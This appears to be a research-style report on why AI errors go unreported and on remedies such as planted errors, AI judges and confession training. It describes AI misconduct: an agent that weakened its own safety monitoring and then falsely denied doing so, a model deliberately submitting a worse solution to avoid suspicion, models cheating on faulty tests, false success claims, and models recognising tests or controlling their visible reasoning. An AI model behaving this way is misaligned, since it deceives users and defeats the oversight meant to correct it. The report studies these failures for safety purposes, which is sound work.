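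Unhappy users in this example are almost ten times as likely to leave a rating as happy ones (11.8% against 1.2%). This difference is enough to make the system look terrible, although nearly nine in ten unhappy users leave no rating.

Now suppose the company encourages satisfied users to leave ratings, and the number of thumbs-up rises from 10 to 100. The apparent quality becomes 100 / 120, or 83%, which is exactly right, but the same 150 failures are still missing from the record. The average can therefore be accurate even when the record omits most of the errors developers need to find, and a model trained on that record would get no negative feedback on the omitted errors.

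The 30 ratings alone can't even reveal which situation the company is in. Let q be the share of good answers. If every rating is honest, then

thumbs-up per interaction = q × satisfied users' rating rate

thumbs-down per interaction = (1 − q) × dissatisfied users' rating rate

These are two equations with three unknowns, so very different systems can produce the same record:

| True failures | Failures reported | Satisfied users who leave a rating | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up |
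|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 of 1,000 | 11.8% | 1.2% | 20 | 10 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 4% | 2% | 20 | 10 |
| 667 of 1,000 | 3% | 3% | 20 | 10 |

Collecting more ratings of the same kind would make the counts more precise but wouldn't show which row is correct. Morandi and Viswanathan found the same problem in several of their statistical models, which could fit the ratings well and still be far from the true quality.

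They suggest comparing the estimate with a small set of interactions whose quality people have judged directly. In the example, a careful check of 100 randomly chosen interactions should find about 17, 50 or 67 failures, depending on the row. Even with a sampling error of seven to ten points either way, this would easily distinguish the first system from the other two, if the checkers could recognise failures.

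## Do AI systems conceal their own failures?

Audits rely on outsiders to find errors. It could be easier to learn about an error from the AI system that made it, because the system often has information its evaluators haven't seen, such as an error message or an empty search result. If AI systems always reported such problems, even a lenient evaluator would miss fewer of them. They don't always report them, but a misleading report isn't necessarily concealment.

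### What would count as concealment

A coding agent's report can leave out a failed fix for quite different reasons, and each would need different evidence.

| What the agent does | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know of the failure | It never tests the fix and assumes that it works | Nothing in its log or reasoning exposes the failure, and it gives the same wrong answer however anyone asks |
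| Knows of the failure and omits it | A test fails, and the report mentions only the tests that passed | The failure appears in its log, and it can describe the failure when someone asks directly |
| Claims success falsely | It reports running a test that it never ran | The log contradicts the report |
| Adapts to the grader | It admits the failure only if it expects a reward for honesty | It behaves differently on the same task when researchers change only its beliefs about the grader |

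False claims are the easiest to detect, because an auditor only needs to compare the report with the log. Yang and colleagues did this and found unsupported or contradicted claims in more than a third of coding agents' reports. But a contradiction doesn't prove an intention to mislead, since an agent may lose track of what it has done. The experiments in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators don't prove intent either, because a model can produce a persuasive wrong answer without having any indication that the answer is wrong.

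### When a search comes back empty

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure that agents can easily miss. Agents often get data by sending a query to another company's server. If the query contains a term the server doesn't recognise, some servers return an empty result instead of an error. On one people-search service, a search for "vp" at companies of a certain size found 28,417 people, while the same search for "vice_president" found none. To the agent, the empty result looks the same as if no such people existed.

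The researchers gave twelve models tasks in everyday language, ran the models' queries on live services and showed them the real responses. The models could try again before answering, within a four-turn limit. A different model then classified the answers.

Of 192 runs, 94 ended on an empty result. In 11 of those, the agent retried with a different term, but none of the retries worked. One agent tried "information security", "security" and then "cybersecurity", but the term the server accepted was "it".

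After an empty result, 41% of answers wrongly told the user that there was nothing to find, and 28% did so without hedging. About another 12% contained an invented figure. But most answers hedged, and Li and colleagues conclude that their data don't support a general charge that agents blindly report false negatives. The models varied a lot. In 9 of its 10 trap cases, one model said without hedging that there was nothing to find, and several of its answers were just the character 0.

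Most of these false negatives look like ignorance. An agent that reports no matches is passing on what the server returned, with little to indicate a misunderstanding. The invented figures are closer to concealment. One model answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies without mentioning that its search had returned nothing, even though the empty result was in its context. This model seems to account for most of the invented figures, so the behaviour may not be common.

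The cause of the empty results was the interface. When the researchers listed the accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable description, failures on the worst-documented term fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89, with the same models. (The authors are affiliated with the company whose service they used to reach the servers, which they disclose. The experiments with agents also covered only three data providers.)

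An empty result at least gives a careful agent a reason to hedge. On another service, the description of one search field mentioned only "used" and "new" cars. When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the AI models requested "used" ones in all 23 attempts. The server returned plausible cars of the wrong kind, and nothing in the response indicated a problem. An honest agent could therefore give the list to a user, who could be satisfied with it.

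### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model can also fail without using any tools, by answering a question when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests this with 6,000 questions in six fields, which an AI system generated from academic and industry sources. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / questions the model didn't answer correctly

A model that always guesses would score 100%, and one that always declines when it would have been wrong would score 0%. The firm reported these rates in October and November 2026:

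| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting and Carbon at a high one, which may explain a little of the difference.

Ordinary accuracy scores don't show these differences. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first has a hallucination rate of 59%, so on average it answers 23.6 of the remaining 40 questions wrongly and declines 16.4. The second has a rate of 4%, so it averages 1.6 wrong answers and declines 38.4. Both get the same score on a test that counts only correct answers, although the first gives its users almost 15 times as many wrong answers.

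Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that such tests also encourage guessing. If a model has a chance p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and declining earns nothing, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs a point, a guess earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and pays only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. At 20%, a guess is worth 0.2 points without the penalty and −0.6 with it.

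This penalty works because the test has an answer key. Suppose instead that an evaluator notices a share d of wrong answers, deducts a point for each, and gives a point for everything else. A guess is then worth

p + (1 − p) × (1 − 2d)

If the evaluator notices half of the wrong answers or fewer, guessing earns a positive reward on average, however unlikely the model is to be right. A developer can therefore penalise every error that evaluators report and still reward guessing, if the evaluators miss enough errors.

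A high hallucination rate isn't proof of concealment, because a model may not be able to tell which of its answers are guesses. To prove concealment, researchers would have to show that the model had some sign of its uncertainty and withheld it. A low rate also has a drawback if the model achieves it by declining questions it could have answered.

### Developers' own honesty tests

Some developers test for concealment more directly and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two such tests:

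- In the coding test, models work on tasks chosen to tempt them into dishonesty. OpenAI counts final messages that misrepresent the work, for example by claiming a check that never happened.
- In the search test, a model receives a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this.

The coding test looks for false claims, while the search test looks for omissions. The newer models did better than their predecessors on both, at maximum effort:

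| Older model | Newer model | Older model's rate of misleading coding reports, relative to newer | Older model's rate of unacknowledged search failures, relative to newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 4 times | 10 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | nearly 8 times | nearly 16 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | more than 3 times | nearly 3 times |

(The results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna come from slightly updated versions of the tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the first row.)

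These are large improvements, but a ratio doesn't show how common the problem is. A fourfold gap could mean 40% versus 10%, or 4% versus 1%. The rates would also differ in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose coding tasks that provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in its products.

OpenAI also tried to estimate behaviour in more typical work. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past use, had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra continue each one, and ran an automatic monitor over the results. The monitor raised a low-severity flag on 19.5% of tasks for Sol and 13.6% for Astra. These flags cover several kinds of misbehaviour, but OpenAI gives overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical low-severity examples. It says that flags for deception and concealed uncertainty both declined.

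Anthropic's tests also show some improvement. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, covers two. MASK measures whether a model under pressure will assert things it believes to be false. Mythos Preview stayed honest 95.4% of the time, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other test used prompts containing a false premise, which Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of the time and Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0% of the time.

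MASK is better evidence about concealment than a false-premise test because it concerns what the model believes, and a model can accept a false premise out of ignorance. Anthropic also tests whether a model claims to have tools it lacks or invents the contents of a missing file, which is similar to OpenAI's search test.

Developers choose how to calculate these results, and the choices can matter. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI revised Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% on the day it launched the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. These rates come from OpenAI's own measure, not the one from Artificial Analysis. After the revision, Sol's rate was nearly five times Astra's, up from about three times. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance.

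### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Some outside testing of Astra is more reassuring, but that testing has a serious weakness. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave a near-final version of the model a simulated research task. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

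In some of the follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction. This was very rare, but it is better evidence of concealment than a mistaken report is, because Astra had produced the false data itself.

However, in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at maximum effort, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, so Apollo doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when tasks where either model showed this awareness were excluded, so stated awareness doesn't explain that improvement.

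Unstated awareness is harder to rule out, and written reasoning may be becoming a less useful guide. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. Astra is also better at controlling its reasoning on request, such as thinking about something unrelated while still answering the question correctly. In reasoning of similar length, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. This ability makes written reasoning less reliable as the main method for telling a lie from a mistake, though it isn't evidence that Astra hides its reasoning unprompted.

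### An agent's false denial

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened its own safety monitoring during a real, routine coding job and then "falsely claimed" to the user that it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agent ran on GPT-6 Astra, the model that had improved greatly in OpenAI's honesty tests.

The agent's statement was false, but the reason for it is unknown. The agent had considered whether to keep the safeguard and had taken ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it, so it had evidently been aware of the monitoring at some point. Simple ignorance is therefore less likely, but it's unclear what the agent was still taking into account when it answered the user.

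OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence and that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company hadn't determined whether the agent was following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The case is strong evidence that a current model can falsely deny to a user what it did, but one case can't show how often this happens.

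### Do models follow what they think the grader wants?

An AI system could exploit a lenient evaluator without telling an obvious lie, by learning what the evaluator accepts and acting accordingly. Models' written reasoning shows signs of this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic documented during its work on Mythos. A model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

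Such remarks are striking, but a model can also act on beliefs about its grader (the process that scores its answers) without writing them down. And a model that wants a high score behaves exactly like one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader:

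1. They wrote descriptions of a fictional world in which the grader wanted one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite.
2. An AI system expanded each description into thousands of documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers.
3. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
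4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

The documents described what each party rewarded but never showed an AI system acting on it, so they gave the models no example to copy. Putting the grader's wishes in the prompt would have been easier, but models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

The grader's preferences had to conflict with the users' because of a problem in early trials. A model that learned only that the grader liked a certain coding style might assume that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake. If users want the opposite, trying to please them no longer explains why the model adopts the style.

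Most of the experiments used harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers measured how far behaviour followed the grader with

gap = logit(rate when the grader wants the behaviour) − logit(rate when the other party wants it)

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x / (1 − x). This scale makes changes comparable even when a behaviour is already very common or very rare.

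They applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, which had received no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model at later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the conflict was between two of those other parties, how much the model favored one over the other changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

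Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Changing the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and about 68 at the late stage. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, produced the same pattern.

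The late model had broken its promise at about the same rate before reading the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they made it dishonest. Most of the difference came from the other copy, which became much more honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The late model could keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on which behavior it expected to be rewarded.

The method also gave sensible results on models with a known history. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. On one of the style choices, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in one model, up from 33 before the training, and 15 in the other, up from 2.

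This is the closest available test of whether AI systems exploit what evaluators accept, and it gives fairly strong evidence that training can make models more responsive to a grader. But it covers one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. These versions also lacked the safety training that OpenAI's released models receive. Training on the documents may have had side effects, though it is harder to see why those would grow so much between the early and late stages. The researchers also had to adjust their method extensively before it worked reliably, so a negative result on another model would be hard to interpret.

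The experiment also tested how models respond to information about what a grader wants, not about what it fails to check. A lenient evaluator may want honest reports but fail to check them. In terms of the inspection game, Højmark and colleagues changed the rewards but not the chance of an audit. A more direct test would teach two copies of a model that the grader wants honesty, but tell only one that the grader rarely checks. If that copy reported fewer of its own failures than the other, it would be exploiting the grader's tolerance.

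## What gets more errors reported?

An error reaches the feedback record only if somebody looks, notices it and reports it, so a remedy achieves little unless it improves the step where errors are being lost. Giving reviewers more to read won't help if they already read everything but dislike objecting, and urging them to speak up will mostly produce false alarms if they can't see the errors. An overseer therefore needs to know which step is losing errors, and one way to find out is to insert some deliberately.

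### Planted errors and random re-checks

Suppose a company slips 200 known errors into the work its reviewers see, and the reviewers report 120 of them. Their catch rate is 60%. If they also recorded 30 natural errors over the same period, the estimated true number is

30 / 0.6 = 50

so about 20 are missing. With 200 planted errors, the real catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%, which gives a 95% range of roughly 45 to 56 natural errors. That range covers only the doubt about the catch rate. The reviewers may also have been lucky or unlucky with the natural errors, and allowing for this widens the range to about 37–63.

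The 60% combines inspection, detection and reporting. To separate them, the company could log which planted errors reviewers opened and ask afterwards which ones they had noticed. If they opened 160, noticed 130 and reported 120, the three rates are 80%, 81% and 92%, and encouraging people to speak up would recover at most 10 more errors.

All of this assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones. If reviewers catch natural errors only half as often, the 30 they recorded imply a total of 100, not 50. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes 357 errors of varying severity that researchers inserted into astrophysics and machine-learning papers to test AI reviewing systems. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, so how careful a system looks can depend on which errors the researchers planted.

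The type of error matters too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A company that planted only false statements would not learn how often its reviewers overlook missing information. Litvak also cautions that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

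False alarms can inflate the estimate. To account for them, *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes in 15 copies of papers to see what share an AI checker found, and separately had people verify the mistakes the checker flagged in a sample of 60 published papers. If people in the company example rejected 6 of the 30 recorded errors, the estimate would fall from 50 to 24 / 0.6, or 40.

Random re-checks look for natural errors directly, so they don't require a guess about how hard those errors are to find. Suppose the 30 recorded errors came from 1,000 outputs, and a slow second check of 200 of the other 970 finds four more. That implies about 19 missing errors and 49 in total, almost the same answer as before. But because the estimate is extrapolated from only four errors, its 95% range runs from about 35 to 79. Planted errors give a more precise estimate, but it could still be wrong,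 while re-checks take a lot of expert time and most of the outputs checked turn out to be fine. Doing both is worthwhile because a large disagreement would suggest that the planted errors are too easy or that the second checkers are missing errors as well.

Either method can also raise the rates it measures. Reviewers who know that some errors are planted have a reason to look for them. Seeing errors more often also makes people more willing to report them, as Epping and colleagues found with images of blood cells. The reform that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful included unannounced backchecks.

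The estimate itself may be useful to reviewers. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked more when the researchers told it that the error rate was higher. With one lookup it found 32% of the planted errors, about twice what a random lookup would have found, and with nine it found them all. A company could therefore encourage checking by telling its reviewers how many errors they probably miss. The effect would fade as the work improved, because reviewers who were honestly told that the error rate was low would have a reason to stop checking.

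### Paying for care

Overseers can't easily pay raters for each error they find, because that rewards raters who leave plenty of errors to find. They also can't always pay raters for being right, because many comparisons between AI answers have no right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying raters according to how consistently they answer.

In one model, a rater considers some comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest. The company wants raters to take more care but can't observe whether they do. It could compare each rater's choices with an expert's, but careful people often disagree with experts for good reasons. The alternative is to show raters the same comparison twice.

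A simplified calculation shows why repetition can be more revealing. Suppose careful raters agree with the expert 70% of the time but always agree with themselves. Let q be the share of comparisons a rater considers carefully. Then

- agreement with the expert = 0.5 + 0.2q
- agreement with their own earlier answer = 0.5 + 0.5q²

A rater who is careful 80% of the time agrees with the expert on 66% of comparisons, and one who is careful 50% of the time agrees on 60%. When shown the same comparison twice, the first rater gives the same answer 82% of the time and the second 62.5%, a gap that is much easier to detect.

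Liu and colleagues then compare two kinds of contract. One pays a fixed bonus to raters who pass a threshold, and the other raises pay in proportion to measured quality. Both leave the company somewhat worse off than if it could see quality directly. With n checked labels, each providing an amount of information I about the rater's care, the shortfall is roughly proportional to

- 1 / √(I × n × log n) for the threshold bonus
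- 1 / (I × n) for proportional pay

Going from 100 checks per rater to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter under proportional pay, but only to about 44% under the threshold bonus. No other type of contract shrinks the shortfall faster than proportional pay. This result assumes that raters can adjust their care gradually. Earlier work found that the threshold bonus does best when raters can only choose between a few fixed levels of effort.

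This scheme rewards attention, so it should increase inspection. It helps detection much less, because a rater who always falls for the more confident answer is still perfectly consistent. It also doesn't help reporting if raters can't say that both answers are wrong.

### Rewards that change during training

An AI auditor is easier to reward for finding errors, because the developer sets its rewards directly. Agarwal and colleagues tested this approach with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, then read the program and either approved it or wrote a test meant to make it fail. The researchers ran the code to determine which copy was right.

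The theory predicts that the pair will keep drifting under any fixed set of rewards, because the auditor has less reason to check when the solver behaves well. The researchers therefore added a controller that could switch between eight sets of rewards. In each of 80 rounds, it trained both models under one set, measured the results on separate tasks and updated its estimate of how well that set worked. It then chose the next set, favouring those that had done well or whose estimates were still uncertain.

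| Training method | Share of all answers that were wrong attempts, at the end |
|---|---|
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, default set | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards, right or wrong only | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The starting figure was 61.9%, so only the adaptive rewards made a real difference. But each row comes from a single training run, and another run could have produced a different result.

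The trained solver was also more cautious on unfamiliar work. On 400 tasks from another set of programming problems, wrong attempts fell to 56.8%, compared with 84.0% under the right-or-wrong rewards. But it declined so many tasks that it solved fewer overall. It did worse than the starting model on the researchers' own scale, which gives a refusal slight credit and an undetected error a heavy penalty.

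A bigger limitation for unreported errors is that the controller needed to know how many errors the auditor had missed. The researchers could count them because programs either pass or fail tests. An overseer who could count missed errors in ordinary work would already have solved most of the problem. The experiment gives stronger evidence that fixed rewards can fail than that adaptive rewards would work where nobody knows the right answer.

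### Do AI judges report more, or miss the same things?

AI judges don't tire as people do and face no social penalty for objecting, so using them should increase both inspection and reporting, and sometimes it does. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models programming tasks that no correct program could pass, because the tests demanded a wrong or contradictory result. Any program that passed had to cheat, typically by including a special case for the faulty test. An AI judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged only 5 of 202 honest solutions. The judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had also written most of the cheating programs, so a model can judge its own work strictly when checking for a known kind of fault.

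Judges do worse when the question is simply which answer is better. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to revise flawed answers, with and without a user's complaint. On real conversations, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The researchers then selected cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem. A strong AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. (A tie counted as a failure.)

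These figures are shaky, because another AI judge decided which problems counted as fixed, and on real conversations it agreed with a human only slightly more often than chance. It was much more reliable on errors the researchers had inserted. On those errors, it chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one.

Which errors the judge misses is more worrying than how many it misses. When the large model acted as the judge, it was less accurate on problems it could fix only with a user's help (72%) than on those it could fix alone (88%). If developers replace users' complaints with such a judge, the record loses the most informative complaints.

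AI judges may also score AI-written work too highly. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared the comments that OpenAI's o1 model and nine teaching assistants wrote on 90 student answers. An AI judge gave the model's comments higher scores than three researchers did. The researchers also rated the model's comments above the assistants' on average, so some of the judge's preference was deserved. The rest is the kind of lenience that would hide errors if one AI system approved work written by a similar one.

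Training can make a judge's lenience worse. Yang and colleagues cite a case in which a model learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making it more accurate. A judge may also reject wrong work for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides collections of flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, programming and other fields, in which experts marked or described the errors. Researchers can use them to test whether a judge found the real mistake or merely answered "wrong". A correct verdict with a false explanation counts as a reported error but misdirects whoever has to fix it.

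AI judges therefore probably restore a lot of reporting for errors that somebody can describe in advance. When they judge open-ended quality, they can be lenient too, and miss the same kinds of error every time. Using several different models helps, as Litvak's pooled result suggests, but more reviewers also raise more false alarms. Planting errors in a judge's workload would show which kinds it misses.

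### Feedback after the consequences

Some errors are invisible until somebody acts on them. Liang and colleagues' *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) helps evaluators detect more of these errors by showing them the consequences before they give feedback. A language model simulates the consequences, because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful.

An example with the paper's scoring shows why this changes the incentive. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. Buying the cheapest suitable television is worth 1, buying nothing 0 and buying an unsuitable one −1. If the assistant honestly says that none is suitable, the customer buys nothing. If it falsely claims that one has 8K, the customer is 90% convinced and buys it.

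| Assistant's answer | Value the customer expects | Value after the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|
| "None of them has 8K" | 0 | 0 |
| "This one has 8K" | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 |

Immediate feedback rewards the lie, and feedback after the outcome punishes it.

The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to be independent of what the assistant said. Suppose it reveals the missing feature with probability s and otherwise shows a happy customer. The lie is worth 1 − 2s on average, so honesty is the better strategy as long as the simulation is right more than half the time. If the assistant's claims could influence the simulation, a more persuasive lie would lower s, and the original problem would return.

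In the shopping experiment, training with simulated outcomes raised both satisfaction and real value, whereas ordinary RLHF raised only satisfaction. The same was true for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. Hindsight-trained models that were trained only on shopping also did better on general tests of truthfulness than models trained on immediate feedback. In an online study, real people got better results from the hindsight-trained assistant and were more satisfied with it. This result matters most because the training feedback came from a simulated customer.

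A simulation can reveal only failures that it can predict. In the shop, the relevant facts fitted in a table of product features. But to expose the database fix that discarded every command, a simulator would have had to detect the bug itself, and it could then have reported the bug directly. Running the code would work better. Developers can also wait for real outcomes, as Cursor does when it measures whether its agent's edits remain in the code, but it may then be hard to link a failure to the answer that caused it.

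### Asking the AI system

AI systems sometimes report errors they haven't mentioned if someone asks. In Ghosh's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 52 times by adding special cases, and never mentioned them while working. When Ghosh asked for a final report on what they had changed and anything the user should know, they disclosed all 52 cheats, and a third model disclosed all three of its own.

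Few remedies are easier than asking for a report, but the contrast exaggerates its effect. The two models wrote almost nothing visible while they worked, so they had little chance to admit anything unprompted. The cheats were also obvious in the code. The everyday reports that Yang and colleagues examined show that asking for a report doesn't guarantee an honest one.

Agents can also report problems before they cheat, if they are given a way to. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight models on nine programming problems with faulty tests. Some had a tool for reporting a faulty test to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both.

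| What the agents had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence in the prompt against cheating | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

Agents that used the tool almost never cheated in the same run, and they solved about as many problems as before. The reports correctly identified the fault 99.4% of the time. But the effect varied between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated slightly more with either the tool or the policy alone, and less only with both. Nine problems are also too few to show how well this would work on other faults.

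Warning agents that their work will be reviewed also reduced cheating, which makes errors rarer but doesn't get more of them reported. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks without a warning, 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the session and 6 when told that a person would review the work. A plain instruction not to write special cases for tests reduced this to 1, so the agent may have been responding as much to what the warning implied about the rules as to the threat of review.

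### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to make admissions a trained habit. Its method, described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), works like this:

1. The model answers the user, and a reward model scores the answer in the usual way.
2. A further message asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about.
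3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. The share of violations it failed to confess therefore depends on how often it misbehaved. If it broke its instructions in 40% of answers, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations. If it broke them in only 10% of answers, it would have failed to confess 44%.

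In one experiment, a weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences of a set length, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by putting a false word count after each sentence. But its confessions became more accurate during the same training, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Solving a hard problem may be nearly impossible, but a model that cheated can point to the evidence. A judge can also check one specific admission more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults.

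The argument depends on how often the judge would catch a false denial. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession, and d the chance that it sees through a denial. Honesty then pays better if

a > 1 − d

If the judge accepts 95% of honest confessions and sees through half of the denials, honesty earns 0.95 on average and denial earns 0.5. If it sees through only 1% of the denials, denial earns 0.99. Confessions should therefore work well for blatant cheating and poorly for subtle faults, which both the judge and other evaluators are most likely to miss. The model might still confess to subtle faults if its training on obvious cases carries over. OpenAI's tests used situations unlike those in training, which is some evidence that it does.

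In a follow-up with improved training, Barak and colleagues found that the model was significantly more likely to say plainly that it had failed an instruction. Results got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without saying why. They also warn that a model may answer every question honestly and still not mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

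Confessions get a model to report more of the errors it has noticed, but they don't help it notice more. For example, a model that wrongly believes its database fix works won't report the fix as an error. OpenAI says almost all the unconfessed errors came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

### When admissions are rewarded, ignored or punished

Most training for checkable tasks neither rewards nor penalises an admission of failure directly. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that already admitted many of its failures on arithmetic puzzles and trained it 20 separate times, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved similar shares of the puzzles (34–49%), but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

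On average this share fell only slightly, from 68% to 63%, and half of the models admitted failure more often. So training on success alone didn't reliably make models report failure less often. Its effect on honesty depended on chance, and even tiny differences in how computers rounded numbers could change the outcome. Results varied less in some other model families, and the main experiments used models far smaller than current commercial ones.

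Feng and colleagues also found signs that training accidentally penalizes models for admitting failure. When an answer fails, training makes all of its text less likely, including the sentence that admits the failure. Shielding that sentence from the penalty in three pairs of runs raised the admission rate by an average of 19 percentage points, but larger follow-ups didn't show that shielding reliably made models more alike.

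The researchers got better results by penalising the model for drifting away from its original behaviour on failed answers, which halved the spread between training runs. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, false claims of success fell from 27% of failures to 14%, and silent endings from 21% to 2%. The penalty also made the smaller model solve somewhat fewer puzzles.

Directly rewarding a model for admitting errors also works, but only while it still admits some. Once it stops, training has no admissions to reward, so a developer who wants honest reports has to start before then.

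Rewarding every admission, true or not, would also encourage false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four traits nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no hidden fault gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession that the question had largely shaped.

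False confessions can outnumber true ones when errors are rare. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 answers are faulty, and a model confesses to 90% of the faulty ones and 20% of the good ones. It makes 45 true confessions and 190 false ones, so only 19% of its confessions are true. If it confesses to 2.5% of the good answers instead, about 65% of its confessions are true. This is why OpenAI rewards accuracy rather than admissions of fault.

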